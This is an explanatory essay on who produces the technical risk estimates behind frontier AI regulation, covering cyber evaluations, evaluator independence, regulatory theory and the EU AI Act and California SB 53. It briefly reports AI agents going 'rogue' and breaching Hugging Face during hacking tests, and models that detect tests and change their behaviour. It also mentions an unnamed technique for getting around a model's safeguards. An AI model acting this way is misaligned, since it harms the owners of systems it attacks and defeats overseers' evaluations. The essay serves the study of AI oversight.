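# Who sets the technical risk estimates behind AI regulation, and how their authority is contested

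## How a technical risk estimate reaches a regulator

A technical risk estimate is a finding about what an AI system can do, or how likely it is to cause harm, that someone offers as grounds for a decision. A company may be deciding whether to release a model, or a government whether to restrict the model or attach duties to it. Such estimates matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models' abilities emerge during training; engineers do not build them in one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Declare and Justify* that developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to show this. A regulator who wants to write a rule therefore depends on whoever ran the tests.

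Who should evaluate AI models became a pressing question in 2026. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In the best-known case, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The heads of the leading companies then promised to submit their models to outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California passed a law on standards for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems against stated criteria, and nearly 30 countries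 backed a statement calling for independent evaluation.

### From a harm to a threshold

An estimate goes through five steps before it can bind anyone. Someone names a possible harm, designs a test that stands in for it, runs the test, infers a level of risk from the result, and compares that level with the threshold at which a duty or restriction begins. Barnett and Thiergart describe AI companies' practice in nearly the same order, but they treat the inference as an unstated assumption that a model probably lacks the dangerous ability if evaluators cannot get it to perform the stand-in tasks.

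In the spring of 2026, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could attack computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test in enough detail to separate what the institute measured from what it decided.

Deciding which harm to assess is entirely a matter of judgement. UK AISI looked at a model that attacks a company's network autonomously after a person directs it to and gives it access. It could instead have chosen a model that coaches an inexperienced hacker, or one that attacks a target nobody gave it, and each would have required a different test. ITPro described the agents that breached Hugging Face as having gone rogue, which puts them closer to a model that attacks without direction. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators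 may be able to show that they have covered the ways a malicious person could misuse a model. They are much less hopeful about showing this for a model acting on its own, because it may find routes that no human considered.

UK AISI cannot test a model's attacks on a working company, so it built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute acknowledges that these design choices make the simulated network easier to attack than a real one.

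A test's omissions matter more when a model fails than when it succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure is reassuring only if success at the stand-in task is necessary for success at the real one. A second simulated network, Cooling Tower, shows how easily a test can miss that condition. It is meant to test attacks on the equipment that runs industrial plants. Mythos Preview could not finish it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so its failure gave little information about whether it could attack that equipment.

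Running the test is the step that comes closest to pure measurement. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, the model took over the entire network three times and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Another laboratory with the same network and model could repeat the count, but UK AISI chose the settings behind it. It allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. Results also depend on the version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which the institute received later, took over The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and finished Cooling Tower in three.

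The same publication contains a plainer example of a measurement that depends on judgements an official would not see in the headline number. UK AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The institute says this cap understates what the models can do. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months.

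The next step is to infer real-world risk from the test results. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has obtained access, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Others drew larger conclusions. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* recounts that Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Safeguards and attackers' habits also affect how much harm follows a release, which weakens the sceptics' point. But the two sides disagree about what the scores imply, so more runs of the same test would not settle the dispute.

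UK AISI tracks progress to inform governments, but it says its evidence cannot tell them when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Developers have written their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in December 2023, has a level called Critical for cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. By the model's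 release on 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that "we believe that Astra meets" the threshold.

The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Under the August announcement, restrictions also began while the company was still unsure. A rule requiring proof first would have let the paused work continue for longer on the same test results.

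Numerical thresholds can depend on judgment just as verbal ones can, although they look firmer. Some laws use a threshold that is easy to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Test scores can depend on how the answers are counted. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90 per cent, so the scoring rule alone determined whether Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for three newer biology tests, and it chose preliminary values with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

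Under established practice in other industries, an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies and analyses particular risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). This order helps to separate risk assessment, which is estimating a risk, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. OpenAI followed this order when it set its Critical level, since its framework predates any model that came near that level. The biology values are less settled, and OpenAI expects to change them as it learns more.

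### Who makes the estimates

Developers, government institutes, private evaluators and expert panels supply these estimates. Developers can examine unreleased versions, training data and internal records, and Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place in-house. Government institutes have legal standing because they are part of the state that may act on their findings. Private evaluators, which may be non-profit or commercial, are separate from the company that built the model. Expert panels, such as the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel, can draw on many disciplines and countries.

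In practice the four often appear together. The Astra system card, in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and safeguards, contains the company's own results, a contribution from UK AISI, and results from testing with private evaluators, including SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan. It also includes a survey of 14 experts, which resembles a small expert panel. All of this reached the public in a document that the developer published.

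### Power to decide and standing to be believed

Formal authority is the power that a law or mandate gives a body over an estimate. Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed on a technical question. A body can have one without the other.

In June 2026 the US government used its formal authority to impose export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic switched them off for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. According to the company's account in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut*, officials gave no detailed reasons, though Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it reviewed demonstrations of the technique and found only a few minor, already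 known weaknesses, which other public models could find without the technique. It was not persuaded by the order but complied. Access returned around the start of July after a government cyber review, according to Ticong (2026) in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. Officials may have had good grounds in June, but outsiders could not judge because officials had not publicly set out their concerns when the order took effect.

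Irregular, by contrast, is a private evaluator and cannot order anyone to do anything. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model tried to attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, against 14 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists Irregular's testing among the expert assessments it used to examine Astra's cyber capability. The firm's influence depends on whether OpenAI and other readers trust its figures.

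### Where an estimate is open to attack

Critics can challenge who made an estimate, who paid for it, what the evaluators saw, how they measured the risk, who set the threshold, and who may publish the result.

Developers' risk estimates attract suspicion whether they are low or high, since a developer may report a low risk to protect a launch or a high risk to advertise its model. Critics accused Anthropic of advertising when it stressed how powerful its models were.

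The most familiar complaint is about payment, because private evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who works on AI auditing laws, told the news outlet CalMatters that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

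Evaluators' access can limit an estimate even when nobody doubts their honesty. UK AISI had little time with Astra, did not complete its tests of the model as an agent, and made no overall claim about how well people could monitor it. The access OpenAI gave the evaluators it placed inside the company has drawn sharper criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access", but a researcher objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

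Disputes over method concern choices such as the token cap and how to treat refusals, and also whether a model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public cyber test, but OpenAI itself warned that exposure to old, published flaws may have inflated the result.

A threshold is more open to challenge when the same party sets and applies it. OpenAI does both under its own framework. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), part of the US government does too. An executive order of 2026 provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability, and participating developers give the government access to models above it for up to 30 days before the first outside release. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research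 centres to assess the evaluation standards and government agencies to make the final decision. It concedes that this would take time and money, but argues that no outsider with the technical knowledge is currently in a position to catch a mistake.

The last point is control over publication, which can make the other five impossible to examine. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. Government bodies face the same problem. The US testing centre CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry.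 Others expect that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

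## Theories of why regulators believe experts, and when they stop

American environmental regulators faced most of these challenges decades before anyone tested an AI model for danger. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, had to decide which chemicals might cause cancer, usually before anyone could prove that they had harmed a person. It relied mainly on animal studies and on a series of assumptions for estimating the risk to people exposed to low doses from the effects of high doses on animals. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes how this work lost credibility and how the agency regained some of it. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, drew much of her theory of expert advice from episodes like this one.

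The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to defend itself by explaining its reasoning. In 1972 it listed seven principles for identifying carcinogens and used them to cancel the registration of the pesticide DDT. Pesticide makers fought such decisions in court, where an agency has to spell out its assumptions. The list had grown to seventeen principles by 1975, and by 1985 a White House science office had written thirty-one. Each written assumption gave opponents something new to dispute. Jasanoff observes that by the mid-1980s, people's positions on cancer risk assessment looked much like their positions on environmental politics in general.

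She explains this by the different ways regulators and researchers use scientific findings. In ordinary research, a finding earns trust as other scientists build on it. A regulator's finding that a chemical causes cancer leads to a legal restriction, and scientists don't test it in their own work, so people judge it by how the agency produced it. The EPA also often had to choose a method before researchers had agreed on one, for example when it measured a rat's exposure to formaldehyde. AI evaluators face the same problem when they decide how to count a model's refusals.

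The theory predicts that hostile scrutiny will weaken an estimate even when nobody could have produced a better one. Lawmakers may eventually stop asking for the estimate. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", which the agency could not define for substances that may have no safe level. Lawsuits blocked its attempts to avoid the question, and the programme nearly stopped. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to require the best achievable control technology instead.

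### Fights over what counts as science

When the pesticide maker Velsicol wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the EPA's cancer principles, the agency stressed that they were policy. But in proceedings against two of Velsicol's pesticides, it asked a judge to accept them as facts.

Gieryn (1983) named this kind of argument in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Boundary work means describing science in a way that sets it apart from some other activity, to gain authority or resources or to keep outsiders from interfering. Scientists do it to expand into areas that another profession claims, to exclude rivals as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, and to avoid blame for how others use their work.

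One of Gieryn's cases is a 1982 National Academy of Sciences panel. Officials feared the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering conference. The panel replied that basic university research contributed very little to the leak, so the government should not restrict it. In the same document, the panel also argued that basic research was essential to American technology. Both descriptions are partly true, so Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, but he thinks scientists' interests explain which one they choose on a given occasion.

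If Gieryn is right, an AI company will call a threshold technical when legislators want to set it, and a policy choice when outside scientists want to review it. His theory is less useful for predicting who will win these disputes. A group can lose its credibility while others go on using some of its claims. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, for example, anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe out of a university chair and the best scientific forums, yet physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas.

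### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that science and policy cannot be fully separated, even when everyone is honest. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

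The threshold for restricting a model depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Suppose the model is dangerous with probability p, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss D, and restricting a harmless one causes a loss R. Tests of the model cannot determine D or R. Restriction is the better choice when pD is greater than (1 − p)R, which means p is greater than R/(R + D). If the two losses are equal, the regulator should restrict the model once the probability passes 50 per cent. If D is nine times R, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if D is 99 times R, it falls to 1 per cent.

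In 1976, a US federal appeals court ruled that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". OpenAI reasoned the same way when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

The best-known objection came from Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should report only the probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that it is correct, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough.

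Heather Douglas gave a more practical reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists face the same choice much earlier, while they are still producing the data. Over twelve years, different pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a carcinogen more than causing needless regulation is more likely to call a borderline slide cancerous. Any probability later calculated from the data depends on these judgements.

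Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but may not count as evidence themselves. OpenAI's cautious scoring of Astra's refusals fits her argument well. Jeffrey's advice still helps here, since OpenAI published both scores and a reader who weighs the errors differently can use the lower one. Publishing both results would be much harder for the hundreds of small choices that go into building a test.

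### The Red Book

In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council made the most influential attempt to separate risk assessment from risk management. Its report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book, divides risk assessment into four parts: whether a substance can cause harm, how harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what overall risk follows. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials weigh that risk against costs, law and politics.

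The committee was responding to a political fight that Jasanoff (2021) recounts in *Back from the Brink*. Industry had complained since the late 1970s that agencies let politics contaminate their science, and under President Reagan this became a demand for one central body to assess risks for every regulator. The committee rejected that proposal and told agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, and to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate.

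The same committee acknowledged that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of the choices inside an assessment, and that these choices still have policy implications when a scientist makes them. Jasanoff finds the report inconsistent because it calls for separating assessment from policy but leaves both with the same agency. This criticism goes a little too far, because an agency can say which parts of its reasoning are evidence and which are policy without assigning them to different staff.

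The separation still holds as a rule about order and disclosure. Officials should not adjust the estimate after learning which answer is convenient, and they should state which assumptions they chose out of caution. But assessors cannot work without values, because the assessment itself involves judgments like those about Douglas's borderline slides. The EPA's experience also shows that disclosure helps critics, because an agency that follows the Red Book faithfully gives them a list of every assumption they might attack.

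*Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) proposes a different standard, the serviceable truth, which is knowledge that scientists find acceptable and that supports a reasoned decision, without sacrificing people exposed to a risk to "an impossible scientific certainty". This standard describes what regulators need better than the ideal of pure assessment does, but it leaves open who decides that the knowledge is good enough, which is what the EPA and its critics were fighting about.

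### Reviewers who answer to both sides

The EPA eventually recovered by letting outsiders check its work, but its first reviewers lacked credibility because they seemed too close to one side. It asked a scientist from the National Cancer Institute to refine its cancer principles, but critics saw him as a supporter of regulation. In 1981 it caused an uproar by defending a lenient policy on formaldehyde, citing a panel made up mostly of industry experts and its own staff.

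The agency did better with its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts. In 1986 the White House budget office tried to rewrite the EPA's new cancer guidelines because it thought they exaggerated risks. The board had reviewed and approved the guidelines, and the EPA used that approval, with help from a powerful congressman, to get them published. Four years later, a committee of the board ranked environmental problems by risk. The committee admitted that its work was more policy-oriented than usual, but the ranking was widely accepted as science. Jasanoff attributes this to the independence of the committee's members. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she concludes more generally that experts and officials create the line between science and policy as they give and take advice.

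The political scientist David Guston thinks some institutions, which he calls boundary organizations, can keep that line stable. According to *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), such a body gives scientists and policymakers something they can each use for their own purposes, such as a shared model or a study. Both groups take part in its work, usually with professional mediators, and it is accountable to each separately. Guston expects it to last as long as both benefit.

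The Health Effects Institute is the case closest to AI evaluation. In the late 1970s, the EPA did not trust the car industry's research on exhaust fumes, and the industry disputed the science behind the EPA's standards. The two set up the institute in 1980 and each paid half of its budget, about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired its board. The sponsors say what research they need and approve appointments to the board, but the institute selects the researchers. A separate committee reviews each study and publishes its criticisms alongside the results.

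In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the institute's research was high-quality but not relevant or timely enough. The reviewers advised it to worry less about balanced funding. Slow, careful work is a larger problem in AI, where an evaluator may have a few weeks with a model before its release.

Political balance doesn't guarantee that an expert advisory body will survive. Both American parties sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, and Guston credits this with keeping it neutral. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it could cut spending. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* raises the more basic objection that, in global policymaking, the idea of a boundary between science and politics doesn't match how the people involved interact. For AI, the idea would need to include at least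 a third side, the companies, because they hold much of the science and are also the subject of the policy.

### Consensus, reputation and capture

Peter Haas, who studies international relations, puts more weight on agreement among experts than on the institutions they work in. In a 1992 article he defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to such a network when they face a problem they don't understand. Its influence lasts longest if its members get posts in ministries and international agencies. One of his cases is the scientists and officials who pressed for limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

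Haas's theory implies that regulators stop listening when experts disagree. He also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, which an interest group would not do. AI risk is a hard case for the theory because its experts disagree, for example over what Mythos Preview's test scores imply. Jasanoff (2020) argues in *Judgment Under Siege* that disagreement is normal in many fields where governments need advice.

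Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, to explain how an agency can be believed for decades despite such disagreement. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her refusal made the FDA famous for protecting patients, and Congress soon gave it more power.

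Carpenter argues that an agency has several audiences, including companies, doctors, politicians and scientists, who judge its technical skill, results, fairness and moral commitment, qualities that can conflict. He would expect an agency to guard most closely against the errors its audiences can see, and the harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. A body can therefore lose its authority after one public disaster even if it has kept it through many technical disputes.

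George Stigler doubted that regulators serve the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule while each voter loses too little to notice. In return, industries give politicians votes and money. He tested this on state limits on truck weights in the 1930s and found looser limits where farmers had more trucks and where the railways had less to fear from competition. Later writers use the term "capture" for any regulator that serves its industry instead of the public.

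Stigler wrote about money and votes and said little about science. If his theory is extended to technical advice, it predicts that officials will believe whichever expert supports the decision industry wants. Strict rules would not disprove it. A large AI company might favour expensive testing requirements because smaller rivals could not afford them.

### A biased adviser in numbers

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a regulator can learn from an adviser with known interests. In the standard example, the true risk is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows the number. The regulator wants a response exactly as strong as the risk, while the adviser wants it stronger by an amount b. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check.

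The regulator cannot believe an exact report. If it did, the adviser would inflate the number by a fixed amount, and the regulator would learn to subtract that amount. The regulator can believe a rough category, such as low, medium or high, and it responds as if the risk were in the middle of that category. The adviser will report honestly as long as exaggerating by a whole category would produce a response further from the one it wants than an honest report would.

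This fixes the width of each category. When the risk lies exactly on the cut point between two categories, the adviser must be indifferent between them, so the response it wants, the cut point plus b, must lie halfway between their midpoints. Each category must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, which limits how many categories there can be.

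When b = 0.05, three categories give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four give 1.2, which exceeds it. The lowest of the three categories has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the next two have widths of about 0.33 and 0.53. This puts the cut points at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the regulator's three responses at about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The advice reduces the regulator's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. When b is 0.25 or more, even two categories are impossible, and the adviser conveys nothing.

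The pattern reverses for an adviser who wants a weaker response, as we would usually expect of a company facing regulation. With the same size of bias, the cut points move to about 0.53 and 0.87. The regulator now learns little from "low risk", which covers more than half of the range, while "high risk" covers only the top 13 per cent and is quite precise. So a developer's warning about its own model should carry more weight than its reassurance. But the regulator has to know which way the adviser is biased, and critics disputed the direction of Anthropic's bias when they accused it of advertising Mythos Preview's dangers.

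If the regulator let the adviser with b = 0.05 make the decision, every response would be wrong by 0.05, for an average squared error of only 0.0025. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in this example, the regulator does better by handing over the decision than by listening to advice whenever the adviser could convey any information. A regulator could therefore rationally give formal authority to an expert whose word it would not fully believe. This result depends on the bias being small and known, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI company.

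The model also leaves out most of what regulators do to protect themselves, such as checking advisers' claims. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when an adviser can prove a claim and cannot forge the proof, a sceptical regulator can treat silence as suspicious and assume the worst until the adviser discloses the facts. AI may weaken this remedy. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training logs is not enough to establish how it would behave elsewhere.

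Advisers who expect to be consulted again also have a reputation to protect, and may give up an advantage now to be believed later. Regulators can consult more than one adviser, and Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found in 2001 that a second adviser always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Five private evaluators who all depend on the same developer for contracts might therefore help a regulator less than five independent ones would.

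### What closeness to industry should do

An evaluator can become close to a company by taking its money, hiring its former staff or working inside its offices. The theories differ on what effect this closeness has.

In Stigler's view, a close relationship gives the company influence over the evaluator, whose findings then shift towards what the company wants. Officials won't necessarily trust the evaluator any less, because they may want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a known bias reduces credibility, so officials should stop acting on the evaluator's reassurances but still act on its warnings. Guston would expect the evaluator to lose less credibility if government or the public had as much influence over it as the company does. Carpenter's account suggests looking at each audience separately, since a company may value an evaluator for the same close relationship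 that makes journalists and legislators doubt it.

Closeness to a company can also improve an evaluator's risk estimate. An evaluator with an employee's access may find a danger that an independent scientist would miss from outside, and might gain influence as a result. Showing that well-connected evaluators have more influence is therefore not enough to establish whether the cause is better information or capture.

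Several kinds of evidence can separate these explanations. Experiments that change only who pays an auditor can show whether payment alters the findings. Surveys can show whether readers discount the same finding when they learn who paid for it. Long disputes, such as the one over nuclear reactor safety, can show whether an expert body keeps its influence after outsiders stop believing it. The most useful comparison is between how officials respond to findings that help a company and to findings that hurt it. If they follow the company's evaluator equally readily in both cases, they are not discounting for bias. If they follow it only when it reassures them, that looks like capture. If they follow it mainly when it warns them, they are behaving much as Crawford and Sobel would expect.

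## What the laws say about who sets the estimate

The theories explain why officials believe one expert over another, but formal authority comes from the law and doesn't depend on belief. To find out who holds it under each law, we can ask who defines the risk, who measures it, who can overrule that measurement, and whether the public learns the result.

Most current laws leave the AI company with most of the authority over its own risk estimate. Legislators describe the harm they fear, and the company picks the tests, runs them and decides what result is too dangerous. Officials can punish the company for hiding or misstating what it did. In the European Union, officials may also test a model themselves and order changes to it.

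The table applies the four questions to the main laws, one bill, one presidential order and one voluntary accord. IVO stands for independent verification organization. The entries for Illinois, Connecticut and the federal bill rely mostly on Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A dash marks a point their summary leaves open.

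| Law or agreement | Who defines the risk | Who measures it | Who can overrule the measurer | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators define systemic risk; companies that sign the Code of Practice set their own acceptance criteria | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code | The European Commission, which can run its own evaluation | Partly: a list of covered models and some summaries |
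| California SB 53 | Legislators define catastrophic risk; the company sets thresholds | The company | No agency, though the state can penalise false statements | Summaries only; assessments of internal use stay confidential |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No new definition; would-be IVOs propose their methods to a state agency | An IVO or registered auditor, if a company hires one | A court can disagree with an audit; the state can remove the auditor | No duty to publish findings |
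| New York RAISE Act | Largely as in California | The company | A state office makes rules and shares enforcement with the attorney general | Largely as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators, in terms of catastrophic risk | The company, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | — | — |
| Connecticut pilot | The state sets risk standards | Up to five approved IVOs | Courts, because certification is not a complete defence | — |
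| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Congress, in terms of catastrophic risk | Licensed IVOs, every six months | — | IVOs report to federal overseers |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency sets a threshold for cyber capability | Government agencies, on models that companies volunteer | Nobody named in the order | No; the process is classified |
| White House accord | No legal definition | The companies and outside auditors | Nobody with legal power to do so | No legal duty to publish |

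### The compute threshold

The EU and California both use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether its risk should be measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

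An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A standard way to estimate the total used in training is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four.

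Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. The EU would presume that a model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, while that training run alone would not bring the model under SB 53. A model with the same number of parameters would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion. The approximation is good enough here, but a company close to a threshold would need a proper count.

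The count also depends on which computation the law includes. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The preamble to the AI Act also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention, so the same model could have a higher total under the AI Act than under SB 53.

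SB 53 helps explain why legislators like to base thresholds on computation. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation does well on the first two points because a company has to plan and pay for it before it has a model to test. A threshold based on capability does badly on them. In August 2026, when Astra already existed, OpenAI was still unsure whether the model met the company's own Critical level.

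Training computation has also tended to rise with capability, and it costs so much that a high threshold spares small companies. SB 53 further limits the burden on small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Choosing a number of operations also has a political advantage, because legislators don't have to decide whose tests to believe. Congress did something similar in 1990 with its list of hazardous air pollutants.

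The main objection is that computation is a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, partly because small models with better data and training methods can outperform much larger ones. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's token limit, so a user can make the same model more dangerous by paying for more computation after training. Neither threshold counts this additional computation.

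Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended the measure in 2024 as a first filter. They argued that it should pick out models for closer assessment but not determine which safeguards a model needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because a later assessment can clear them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, because the filter never selects those models for assessment.

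That second problem is less serious in the EU than in California, so Heim and Koessler's defence suits the EU's law much better. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside SB 53 until lawmakers changed the definition.

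### The European Commission's power to check

The AI Act defines systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced general-purpose models and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. It may then argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk, and the company must meet the duties that follow.

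When the evidence is unclear, the presumption applies, because the company has to prove the exception. In placing the burden of proof there, the EU has made the kind of value judgement Rudner described, treating missing a dangerous model as worse than burdening a safe one.

The company still does most of the measuring. It must evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

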